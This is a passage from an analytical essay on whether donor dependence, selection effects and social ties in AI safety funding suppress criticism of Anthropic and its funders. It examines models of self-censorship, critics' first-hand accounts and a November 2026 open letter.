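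Other punishments, such as the cooling of a friendship, grow with the offence. If the authority also overlooks many small offences, moderate critics say what they think and the harshest ones tone themselves down. This may be closer to what happens in conversation, where expressing mild doubt about a friend's employer does little harm to the friendship and often goes unnoticed.

The authority in the model dislikes all dissent, which is a poor description of Coefficient Giving, since it has publicly asked others to correct its blind spots. But the results also hold when people act on rough guesses about what the authority will do, so a tolerant donor would still hear little criticism if grantees wrongly believed it was touchy. Daymude and colleagues give a real example of people changing their behaviour without a direct threat. After the public learned about American internet surveillance in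 June 2013, traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell at once, though the government had not changed what it tolerated or how it punished.

They also found that an authority can silence all dissent without ever punishing anyone, if it tolerates no dissent, detects all of it, and credibly threatens severe enough punishment. A donor's record of never having cancelled a grant over a critique is therefore weak evidence that its grantees feel free to criticize it, since the donor would have the same record if they were all too afraid to.

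### Selection among honest researchers

Funding can also change the balance of opinion in a field when nobody withholds criticism. In a hypothetical field of 100 safety groups, 50 favour a company's strategy and 50 are sceptical. Each year donors renew 90% of the favourable groups and 80% of the sceptical ones. After five years, an average of 50 × 0.9⁵ = 29.5 favourable groups and 50 × 0.8⁵ = 16.4 sceptical ones remain. Sceptics have fallen from 50% of the field to 36%, though nobody changed their mind. After ten years they make up 24%.

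The donors might not notice. In the first year they would drop ten sceptical groups and five favourable ones. Even if both kinds of group had the same 85% chance of renewal, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one year in five. Each refusal would also have a respectable reason, such as a vague proposal or a departing director.

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) presents a computer model of this process. Holman and Bruner wanted to explain a disaster with heart drugs in which, they argue, prominent researchers held the same views before and after drug companies began to fund them. The model has 20 researchers and two options, such as withholding a drug and giving it, with true success rates of 50% and 45% respectively. In each round, every researcher tests the option they currently think is better, at first between 50 and 100 times. They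 then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues in their network, following Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. Nobody lies, and receiving money does not affect anyone's judgement.

The researchers do differ in their methods, because two people who give the same drug may count different things as a success. The model therefore gives each researcher their own success rates, picked at random around the true ones. Someone with an unlucky pick will honestly find that the drug works better than doing nothing. Each round, there is also a 2% chance that one researcher leaves and a newcomer replaces them. The newcomer copies an existing researcher's method, and those who run the most trials are the most likely to be copied.

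All the company does is pay for extra trials by researchers whose methods already make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. Suppose its money raises one researcher's output from 75 trials a round to 175, while everyone else stays at 75. That researcher now has more than twice the influence on colleagues' beliefs, and the chance that the next newcomer copies their method rises from about 5% to 11%. In the simulations, even modest funding made the field significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further. This selection didn't occur when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had nobody to favour.

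Holman and Bruner then added an independent public funder. Supporting the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because the company's money had helped its favourites become productive. The field became significantly more reliable when the public funder ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

Selection can happen without a bad motive, so it could affect AI safety even though most donors there presumably want to know which strategies work, whereas a drug company wants its product to look good. It needs a funder with a consistent preference, researchers whose methods differ, and newcomers who learn from whoever produces the most. AI safety seems to meet all of these conditions, since a well-funded group can publish more and mentor more people. This process should spread the right methods faster if the funder happens to prefer them, but nobody would find out if it preferred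 the wrong ones. A large trial eventually showed that the heart drugs were killing people, and AI safety has no equivalent test of a company's whole strategy.

The result about independent funders also matters for the Anthropic employees who will soon be choosing charities. If they look for the groups with the most staff and publications, they will mostly repeat Coefficient Giving's past choices, and the field could remain almost as uniform as before despite having many more donors.

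### Friends, shared information and silence

Friends influence one another partly by sharing information. Suppose five reviewers examine a company's safety plan, and each has a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on the same engineer's explanation over dinner and so make the same mistakes, all five will miss it in one case out of five, as often as a single reviewer would.

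People in AI safety get a lot of their information about Anthropic from people who work there. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. A researcher at that conference was far more likely to hear Anthropic's account of its plans than a competitor's. Many organisations that monitor AI companies also employ people who share a worldview with Anthropic's staff and so may start out finding the company's explanations plausible.

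Friendship can also help people voice doubts. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, surveyed outside directors of medium-sized American companies, who are supposed to judge the company's strategy objectively. When a company was doing badly, these directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their worries, an error psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. This made them less likely to speak up. The error was most likely on boards where directors had few friends among their colleagues.

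The Stanford Social Innovation Review illustrated the study with a charity in Denver that campaigned for legal needle exchange in the 1990s. After the city council refused, one board member proposed running an exchange illegally. The other eight were uncomfortable with the idea, but they sat through months of planning meetings without objecting because nobody else objected. When the vice president, Mary Seawell, spoke up, several others quickly agreed with her. The quarrel that followed started the charity's collapse, so the members had some reason to be reluctant to start it.

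In Westphal and Bednar's study, the friendships that helped were among the people doing the checking. A METR researcher who trusts her colleagues may find it easier to tell them she doubts Anthropic's plan, while a friendship with someone at Anthropic makes the same doubt more awkward to publish. This would explain why social ties sometimes encourage criticism and sometimes discourage it, but it is a guess. Psychologists had not worked out when ties have each effect by the time the study was published.

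Silence is especially misleading when people also pretend to agree. Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from the one a person holds privately. A researcher who doubts a company's strategy and says nothing is censoring herself. If she signs a letter praising the strategy, she is falsifying her preference, and her signature will make the next researcher with doubts feel more alone.

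In his model, people switch sides once they expect enough others to support the opposition, and the number they need varies from person to person. Suppose ten researchers all privately doubt a company's plan. The boldest will say so after one other person has, the next after two others have, and so on up to the most cautious, who waits for ten. All ten stay silent, and an observer would conclude that they support the plan. Now add an eleventh doubter who doesn't need company. She speaks, the boldest of the ten joins her, then the next, and soon all eleven are openly critical, even though the original ten have the same opinions as before.

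This is why Kuran thinks revolutions surprise even well-informed people. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, 16 months before he fled the country. AI safety researchers risk far less than Iranian protesters did, but a funder who judges the field's opinion from its public statements could make the same mistake.

Over time, hidden doubt can also lead to real agreement. Newcomers can't weigh objections they never hear, so they may come to sincerely support a strategy that their older colleagues only pretended to support out of fear. A survey would then find that the newcomers sincerely agree, but it might not show that their agreement began with their colleagues' fear of objecting.

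### Is the field a Moloch?

In March 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum combined several of these mechanisms into one argument about Anthropic. Effective altruists decided early on that AI safety was a top priority, and some of them went to work at AI companies. Anthropic became very valuable and made its employees rich. Much of their money is likely to go to charities that effective altruists recommend, including organisations that evaluate Anthropic. Nobody designed this loop, which the writer called a Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a trap in which everyone acts reasonably but produces an outcome nobody wants. The writer admitted that Alexander's traps involve competitors, whereas this one involves a community whose members cooperate.

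The writer expected donors to favour groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation, such as evaluators whose tests feed into its safety policy, and to give little to groups that want Anthropic to slow down or stop. Donors wouldn't have to coordinate for this to happen. The writer thought their shared employer, friends, advisers and financial interest in the company would make their choices similar enough, even if some of them funded Anthropic's critics. A commenter rejected the comparison with a trap, arguing that nobody forces Anthropic to do what it does.

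The argument is persuasive about the risk, but the writer goes too far in calling funding dependence "capture". On the writer's definition, a group is captured once its dependence weakens its capacity to publish findings that would hurt its donors, even if it has never needed to publish any. A group could then meet the definition without ever having softened its criticism, and nothing it published could show that it wasn't captured.

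The writer did make predictions that others can check in 2031, which few critics of AI safety funding have done. One is that money from Anthropic shares will come to dominate the funding of AI safety nonprofits, making up more than 40% of it. That could easily happen. The eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin* will probably give about $1.8 billion in 2026. If other giving stayed at that level, Anthropic's founders and staff would reach 40% by giving $1.2 billion a year, a small fraction of what the co-founders have pledged. But this prediction is only about dependence, so it would come true even if every one of those donors funded fierce criticism of Anthropic.

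The writer also predicts, more usefully, that organisations that have called for binding limits on frontier AI development will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. This could have innocent causes. Some of these organisations lobby governments, which American private foundations can seldom fund, and others may do poor work. A better test would compare what the same organisations receive from Anthropic's staff with what they receive from donors with no money in AI. If both groups gave less, poor work would be a likely explanation, but if only Anthropic's staff did, a likely explanation would be their interests or their beliefs.

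The writer expects METR's budget to grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other non-industry sources. This prediction hardly tests whether donors are fair, because METR restricts donations from people at AI companies. Those rules would limit its share of any large increase in Anthropic money even if the donors were fair.

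The writer also said it would count against the argument if non-industry sources provided more than half of all AI safety funding and safety organisations produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic. The funding condition could be met even if the 40% prediction came true, for instance if Anthropic money made up 45% of the total and non-industry money 55%. The second condition depends on governments, which might ignore good work by independent critics. A failure to constrain Anthropic would therefore be little evidence that anyone had been afraid to criticize it.

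### Telling fear from agreement

The best objection to the argument that dependence weakens criticism is that a community may simply be funding what it believes in. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving, under its old name, was paying for AI safety work before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so a stake in Anthropic can't explain why it started. Donors may sincerely think that dangerous AI is coming and that a careful company among the leaders is the best available hope. They will then tend to fund researchers who agree, some of whom will have friends at the company, and from outside this would look much like capture.

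Grantees may also be less afraid than the expected-cost example assumes. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, describes a community with enough trust that grantees can be unusually frank with grantmakers. If so, the director in the example could call her donor, learn that the critique would cause no offence, and publish it. But grantees can also be frank with grantmakers in private and still soften what they publish, which leaves the public uninformed.

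Researchers can all be sincere and their field can still reach the wrong conclusions, as happened in Holman and Bruner's model. If sceptical groups lose their grants because their arguments are worse, a field with 36% sceptics is healthier than one with 50%. But if they lose them because grantmakers find familiar conclusions more convincing, part of the field's apparent consensus comes from its funding.

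Some observations would be more likely if people were afraid than if they agreed:

| What to compare | If people are afraid | If people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and anonymous answers to the same question | Anonymous answers are more critical | The answers match |
| A group's statements before and after its funding changes | It criticizes a former donor's allies more, and a new donor's allies less | Its views change only with the evidence |
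| Researchers' doubts and their estimates of colleagues' doubts | They think they are more alone than they are | Their estimates are roughly right |
| Drafts and published versions | Criticism of a donor's allies becomes milder, but criticism of other companies doesn't | Editors treat all companies alike |
| What happens after a respected person speaks out | Others quickly reveal doubts they wrote down long ago | Others respond to the new arguments, or not at all |

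Anonymous surveys are probably the cheapest of these, but AI safety is so small that a job title and a city can identify a respondent. A list experiment avoids this problem by showing every respondent a list of harmless statements and asking only how many they agree with. For a random half of the respondents, the list includes one extra statement, such as that Anthropic should stop training larger models. The difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the extra statement, and usually nobody can tell which respondents those are. The estimate is imprecise, though. With 400 respondents whose counts typically differ from the average by about one, the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points, so the experiment would detect only a large gap between public and private opinion.

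A change in a group's funding is weak evidence of how funding affects criticism if the group's opinions caused the change. A group that attacks Anthropic and then loses a grant may be louder afterwards because it is angry. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers a cleaner comparison, because its grantees lost money regardless of anything they had said. Many of them must have come to rely more on Open Philanthropy. If fear matters, they should have become more careful about criticizing Open Philanthropy and its allies than similar groups that had never received FTX money. Most of what these groups published before and after the collapse should still be available, so somebody could check this.

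None of these comparisons can rule out selection, since people who honestly agree will give the same answer with or without their names attached. To test for selection, researchers would need to see the applications that funders rejected. One group of reviewers could score old proposals for quality with every passage about a company's strategy removed, while another group recorded whether those passages were favourable or sceptical. If sceptical proposals won less money than favourable ones of the same quality, the funder's preferences would be shaping the field's opinion. Coefficient Giving has the most files of this kind and could open a sample to outside researchers, though the files would not include sceptics who never applied.

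## What have critics of the field's funders and leaders reported?

Until somebody runs tests like these, most of the direct evidence comes from people who criticized the field's funders or leading thinkers and then described how doing so hurt them. Outsiders can check some of these accounts much better than others.

### "Democratising Risk"

At the end of 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a long critique of their own field, the study of existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that an approach they call techno-utopian dominates the field.

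The approach combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology, for instance by becoming beings with far longer and happier lives. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible to exist, no matter who has it or when. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some decisions, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the very distant future. For someone who accepts all three, losing a vast and technologically advanced future is about the worst thing that could happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp point out the odd result that people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would fall into the same category as people wiped out by a nuclear war.

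Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also worry that such large stakes could make dangerous emergency measures look reasonable. They recommend separating the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of extinction, borrowing methods from disaster research, and giving a wider public a say in the field's policy advice.

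Cremer and Kemp criticised a set of ideas rather than any AI company's plan, but people who held those ideas were paying for much of the field. They say the writing of Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, strongly echoes the techno-utopian approach. Bostrom ran Cremer's institute, and the pair record in a footnote that Open Philanthropy had given it over $14 million and that Jaan Tallinn had co-founded Kemp's centre.

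When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. People had disagreed with them about whether to publish, whether funders would turn against them and their institutions, and whether the authors they criticized would be upset. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half of whom she and Kemp had picked as likely sceptics. Some people tried to stop publication, largely, she said, for fear of offending funders. Several were senior scholars, who told the pair privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

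Cremer added that she didn't know whether this fear was justified. She doesn't mention any funder threatening them or any grant they lost. The pressure she describes came from colleagues acting on guesses about what a donor would want. Losing a mentor is still harmful, whether or not Open Philanthropy would have minded the paper.

Reviews can also be hostile for reasons other than fear of upsetting donors. The paper covers a lot of ground, and one later critic complained that it dismissed total utilitarianism, longtermism and expected utility theory in about a page each. The same critic said there was no evidence that Cremer and Kemp had been treated as they claimed. Cremer thought reviewers had demanded far more proof from her than from authors with orthodox views, and that the best predictor of a hostile review was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. But people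 who identify with the movement are more likely both to hold the beliefs under attack and to worry about its donors, so honest disagreement would explain this pattern about as well as fear would. The 28 drafts and the reviewers' comments would help distinguish the two explanations, if the reviewers agreed to release them.

Cremer's most telling evidence comes from people who agreed with her. She reports that many thanked her and her co-author in private for writing something they wouldn't have dared to write themselves. Some said they had reached the same conclusions independently but asked not to be named. The account is second-hand and gives no numbers, but honest disagreement can't explain why these people kept their agreement private.

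In the comments, William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, said it pained him that people had discouraged Cremer and Kemp from publishing. He invited anyone who wanted to write in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas to contact him about funding. Other readers admired this response, and it counts against the idea that the movement's leaders wanted critics punished. But the scholars had been afraid of Open Philanthropy, which MacAskill did not speak for, and he made the offer after the pair had taken the risk.

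Cremer and Kemp (2024) republished the argument in *Democratising Risk* as a chapter of an open-access academic book, and kept the remark about Karnofsky. Nobody managed to suppress this critique, but its authors were unusually persistent, and most people would have given up well before the 28th draft.

### Critics who hid their names

Cremer and Kemp considered publishing anonymously but decided against it. Ten other critics published "Doing EA Better", a very long critique of effective altruism, anonymously in 2023. They had written most of it before FTX collapsed. They argued that the movement welcomes shallow criticism but resists deep criticism, and that people who disagree with its orthodoxy keep quiet or use pseudonyms because they fear losing funding and access.

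A former researcher at a prominent effective altruist organisation asked a post's pseudonymous authors for examples. They cited "Democratising Risk", their own post, and some commenters who said they had held back on particular issues. They said they had so few examples because frightened critics don't publish. The researcher replied that it was self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then cite the pseudonym as proof that people need one. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a counterexample, having criticized the movement's views on economic growth while very young and benefited from it. Another was a more recent post that used interest rates to question forecasts that powerful AI would arrive soon. It won a lot of support even though its authors were not well known.

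The objection is right that a lack of deep criticism could also mean that people have few deep complaints. But the counterexamples are weaker than they look. Aschenbrenner and the interest-rate post disputed particular beliefs, and a donor could accept their arguments without giving up any control over money. "Doing EA Better", by contrast, called for members of the movement to help decide how to spend some of the money. Its authors also told the researcher that someone with a recognised name and mostly orthodox views was badly placed to judge how the movement treats other critics. That seems fair, though it can't replace evidence.

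Someone could test the claim about deep criticism in "Doing EA Better" by fixing in advance what "deep" means. Readers who didn't know how the community had received a set of critical posts could score each one on how well it was argued, and on how much money or authority particular people would lose if it were right. If the community had welcomed well-argued posts that threatened nobody's position but rejected equally well-argued posts that did, that would strongly support the claim. The ten people who wrote "Doing EA Better" anonymously gave up the credit for a widely discussed piece of work, so they probably expected signing it to harm them, but they may have been wrong.

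*Critiques of Prominent AI Safety Labs*, an anonymous series that began in 2023, dealt with organisations that had received more than $10 million a year, among them Redwood Research and Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. The case for anonymity is strong because a group of that size is a likely employer or collaborator for almost anyone qualified to criticise it. How much anonymity harms a critique depends on what it alleges. Anyone can compare a group's published research with the grants it received, without knowing who suggested the comparison. An allegation that managers mistreat their staff depends much more on the witness's credibility, and readers can't tell whether an anonymous witness is a worried colleague, a competitor for the same grants or somebody the group refused to hire.

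A forum post alleged that close personal connections with Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary for technical AI safety groups that wanted substantial funding, and that living in the San Francisco Bay Area was a must. One reader replied that the post listed only some of the funded groups, and published the figures for every public grant of $1 million or more in 2021 and 2022. This reader agreed that the connections existed but thought the post had the cause backwards. In the reader's account, people who care about AI safety move to Berkeley to be near others in the field, then share offices and parties with the grantmakers and sometimes date them. A list of grants can't show whether those relationships also helped anyone get money.

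### Oliver Habryka and Good Ventures

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. He is probably the most persistent public critic of Open Philanthropy among people it has funded. Much of the dispute took place in public, where the donor answered him.

Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 prompted criticism from Habryka. He listed the areas he knew about: the rationality community (the people around LessWrong, who are interested in clear reasoning and AI risk), the moral status of digital minds, the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, human genetic engineering, and anything politically right-leaning. His main objection was that an organisation doing good AI safety work could lose all its funding if it was also involved in an excluded area. He called this a blacklist and said that several Open Philanthropy employees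 had confirmed to him that the cuts worked this way.

In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Dustin Moskovitz accepted much of this description. He wrote that he couldn't know every grantee, couldn't escape responsibility for what they did, and didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either, so he had needed to cut in "broad strokes". He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, even if funding it seemed likely to do more good than harm. (He has since deleted his account, so the comments now appear without his name, but the people replying address him as Dustin.)

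He also wrote that, if Habryka was right about how Open Philanthropy's employees felt, there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. Donors seldom admit this publicly, but his admission was mainly about Open Philanthropy's employees, and he was relying on Habryka's impression of them.

In 2024, Habryka claimed more broadly that to keep Open Philanthropy's money, an organisation had to avoid anything weird, controversial or annoying to its allies. He added that nobody would ever state these conditions, and that groups that didn't pick up on them would see their funding shrink. He labelled this as speculation about people who had reasons to hide what they were doing. The claim is very hard to refute, because he could treat the lack of any stated condition as consistent with it.

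His specific guesses are easier to check, and their record is mixed. He thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, but the large grant it received in November 2025 proved him wrong. He was right that some right-leaning work was excluded, although he exaggerated how much. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding research on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, which confirms that there had been limits and that they could change. By 2026 some of Moskovitz's money was in Lightcone Commons, the fund Habryka started, so years of harsh criticism hadn't permanently cut Habryka off. Few grantees have his reputation, and a less well-known critic might not have been able to repair the relationship.

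In April 2025 Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton interviewed Oliver Habryka for the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024. From then on, he said, projects had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to send anyone to record a reply but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

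People still disagree about whether reputation was the real motive. In 2024 Moskovitz at first agreed with Habryka that it was part of the reason, then withdrew the remark because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He said "PR risk" was too narrow a description because controversial grants also used up his energy, attention and political influence. Some people discussing *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* thought Habryka's account left out too much of this, while another reader thought Moskovitz had confirmed its broad outline. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, who said they knew little of the background, suggested that Moskovitz's main motive was moral objection to views he associated with the rationality community.

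A donor's motive for ending a grant makes little practical difference to the group that lost it, but it matters for criticism of AI companies. A donor who dislikes public fights might stop funding a group that loudly attacked Anthropic, while one who objects only to certain political views would have no reason to mind the attack.

### Did the funder object to criticism of AI companies?

Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy and had earlier sat on Anthropic's board. In November 2024, he wrote as lukeprog (2024) in *lukeprog's Quick takes* to correct what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's grants. He said that it turned down the vast majority of opportunities it saw, and that most guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He also said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who didn't think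 AI posed catastrophic risks. He thought leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions. He wrote that several grantees regularly criticized those companies, but he thought such criticism was too rare.

Some readers doubted that Open Philanthropy's grantees criticized companies much, so a colleague of Muehlhauser's collected examples. Two were by journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded, and Muehlhauser corrected the list. The remaining examples show that the funder did not forbid such criticism. But because the colleague had gone looking for critics, the examples can't show whether grantees criticized companies as often as similar people with other funders did.

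Muehlhauser also said that groups Good Ventures wouldn't support could often get money from other donors his organisation advised. Habryka replied that these donors hardly mattered in practice, because about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. He acknowledged that the other donors declined most of its recommendations, but said they still ended up funding many of the groups. He also said that right-leaning AI policy lacked promising projects rather than money. Habryka suspected that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could run them.

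Habryka, a hostile critic with good contacts, thought that funders put only modest pressure on critics of Anthropic. He thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, since its relations with that company had already broken down. He considered criticizing Anthropic "slightly risky". Grantees could mix praise with criticism, he thought, but telling Anthropic that it was harming the world or should stop was bad for their prospects. The pressure he described therefore applies to challenges to the company's whole strategy. He added that Open Philanthropy had become more reasonable about this, and that its worst failures lay elsewhere.

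Another critic in the same discussion, who cared less about the rationality community, described a subtler influence. He said people around Open Philanthropy were expected to check with others before acting, and were blamed more for doing something than for doing nothing. He also thought the funder had steered talented people towards evaluating models and writing company safety policies because it was biased towards trusting AI companies. But he acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's staff may instead have been less sure than he was how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe.

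Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, gave a very different account after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. He wrote that the people who had led the funder's thinking on AI had never pressed him to play down his concerns. Redwood depends heavily on the funder, so he had a reason to be kind, but in the same comment he called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's position on the likelihood of an AI takeover indefensible. Habryka replied that Shlegeris was defending people who had mostly left, whereas the original complaint was about those now in charge.

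The dispute also shows that criticism can hurt the critics' own side by making a donor less open, which leaves grantees to guess more about the donor's reasons. Moskovitz said he would explain less in future because people on the forum used every additional detail to attack him.

### PauseAI US and the charge of protecting Anthropic

PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. When somebody suggested that its fundraising difficulties showed a lack of enthusiasm among the major funders, its head, Holly Elmore, answered that Open Philanthropy had given her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win. This is the most serious of these accusations because it alleges that a funder deliberately withheld money from a critic, whereas Cremer and Habryka had mostly described people guessing at a donor's wishes.

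Elmore gave no evidence of the motive in that comment. lukeprog's post gave Open Philanthropy's general position that outsiders usually guess its reasons wrongly, but that doesn't answer her particular charge. A funder could have refused for other reasons, such as the legal limits on paying for lobbying. It could also want a pause but dislike how this group campaigned for one. The international organisation, PauseAI, has itself withdrawn its endorsement of the US group (*PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*), and it is unlikely to have done so because it wanted Anthropic to win.

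Elmore also said that her own group was not especially short of money for its age, and named the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. She thought its income was healthier than that of charities that relied on Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes from Tallinn, who was an early investor in Anthropic but is evidently willing to fund people who would like to halt its work. He also supported the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wanted to restrain AI development and later faced closure for lack of money.

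One of that group's sympathizers still suspected that funders' investments and friendships bias them against organisations that might succeed in slowing AI down. Tallinn could be an exception, but his example means critics can't infer a funder's motive from its shareholdings alone. Elmore's charge would need more direct evidence, such as an email or a former grantmaker's account of how the decision was made.

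### How common is the fear?

These accounts establish that some people in the field were afraid to criticize its funders and leaders, and that a few lost collaborators or mentors when they did. They don't show how many others share that fear. If a field of 1,000 people produced ten public complaints, that could mean 1% of the field was afraid and all of them complained, or that half the field was afraid and only one in 50 of them complained.

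The people who speak up are also unusual. Habryka and Elmore had other sources of money, and "Doing EA Better" appeared anonymously. Someone with a single grant, a visa that depends on it and no reputation outside the field has more to fear and is much less likely to speak up. The reports could also overstate retaliation, because a person whose proposal was weak may sincerely believe that a donor punished them for their opinions.

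Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* reports that when its staff casually suggested an activity, a grantee would occasionally come back with a major proposal to do it, even when the grantee had good reasons to think it was a bad idea. A casual remark about a critique of Anthropic could presumably redirect a grantee's work in the same way. The staff's account is better evidence than most of the complaints, because the funder had nothing to gain by making it up.

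Open Philanthropy also sent grantees a periodic survey that they could answer anonymously, to learn what they really thought. Such a survey could include questions about whether they had dropped or softened a public criticism in the past year, whom it concerned and what they feared. It would miss rejected applicants, so someone other than the funder would need to ask them the same questions. Comparing groups at different points in their grants could also help show whether fear of losing money matters. Renewal dates mostly depend on when a grant began, so if that fear matters, groups a few months from renewal should report more softened criticism than groups that have just received three years of funding.

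## Did safety groups stay silent about Anthropic in November 2026 for fear of losing money?

Anonymous answers from grantees would have helped settle a dispute that began in November 2026. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short letter that anyone could sign online. The signers object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing to build it first. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

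Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, wrote that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign it without risking relationships or future funding. He didn't name the groups, say how many there were, or describe any case in which Anthropic had threatened a group or withdrawn money from one. His claim rests on his own account of private conversations. It could still be true, since groups can fear a donor who has never threatened anyone.

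But those conversations may have misled Hendrycks. Telling him "I agree, but I can't afford to sign" is easier than telling him that his statement is unfair, and it ends the discussion politely. Some groups may have overstated their agreement with him, just as others may overstate their agreement with a donor. Hendrycks also had a reason to believe them, because an organiser who can't recruit the groups that know a subject best would much rather think they were afraid to sign than that they disagreed with him.

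### Who signed

The Center for AI Safety's press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the Center as joining a coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center's newsletter, that the Center had led the statement. A group that refused to sign was therefore turning down Hendrycks's organisation in particular, and its opinion of him may have affected its answer.

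The launch-day list has 92 names, including two Nobel laureates, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, several novelists and a former prime minister of Nepal. Only about 17 of the 92 gave an affiliation with an organisation that works mainly on the risks of advanced AI, and about a dozen of those belong to groups that campaign for limits on AI. None of the 92 listed METR, Redwood Research, Epoch AI or Transluce as their employer, though some later signers may work at one of them. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signers by the evening of November 19, and Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 by November 24.

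Public records say something about who pays for the signers' organisations, but they are incomplete:

| Signer | Organisation | Known sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Jason Van Beek | Future of Life Institute | Mainly a very large cryptocurrency gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum |
| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others |
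| Nate Soares | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Private donors, with large grants from Open Philanthropy up to 2020 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Resolution | $160 million from Coefficient Giving |
| Mark Nitzberg | Center for Human-Compatible AI, University of California, Berkeley | Donors that have included Open Philanthropy |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Donors that have included Open Philanthropy |

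Two other signers, Stephen Casper of Harvard and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, do technical research on AI safety but have university posts.

The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI US, which can manage without Coefficient Giving, were both willing to sign. This fits Hendrycks's claim, but both groups also want companies to slow down or stop, so they would probably have signed whoever funded them. Groups with milder opinions of Anthropic may find it easier to get money from its friends, in which case their opinions would explain both their funding and their silence.

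Irving's signature is the best evidence against a general fear of Coefficient Giving, which funds his organisation. He also had an old professional tie to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They wrote a well-known paper on AI safety together in 2018, when both worked at OpenAI. But Irving may have had less to lose than the size of the grant suggests, because Coefficient Giving had already approved the money and would struggle to replace a scientist of his standing.

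A sample this small can show that some people with ties to Coefficient Giving were willing to sign, but not whether such people were less willing than others. Answering that requires knowing whom the Center approached. Suppose eight signers came from independently funded groups and four from groups that rely on Coefficient Giving. If the Center had approached 20 independent groups and 40 dependent ones, their signing rates would be 40% and 10%, which would fit Hendrycks's account well. If it had approached 40 independent groups and 20 dependent ones, both rates would be 20%. The Center presumably knows the real numbers, but Hendrycks didn't give them.

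### Whose money would a signer have lost?

Hendrycks wrote of future funding, which makes Anthropic's employees more plausible than Dustin Moskovitz as the donors whose money groups feared losing. According to the New York Times article that Jacobine reproduced, Moskovitz had worried in several social media posts that Anthropic was moving too fast for society to control. He had also fallen out with OpenAI's leaders after donating to it early on, so he didn't defend every company he had backed. A grantee that read his posts had some reason to think it could criticize Anthropic's speed without losing Coefficient Giving's support, though the statement's attack on the company's motives went further than anything he had said.

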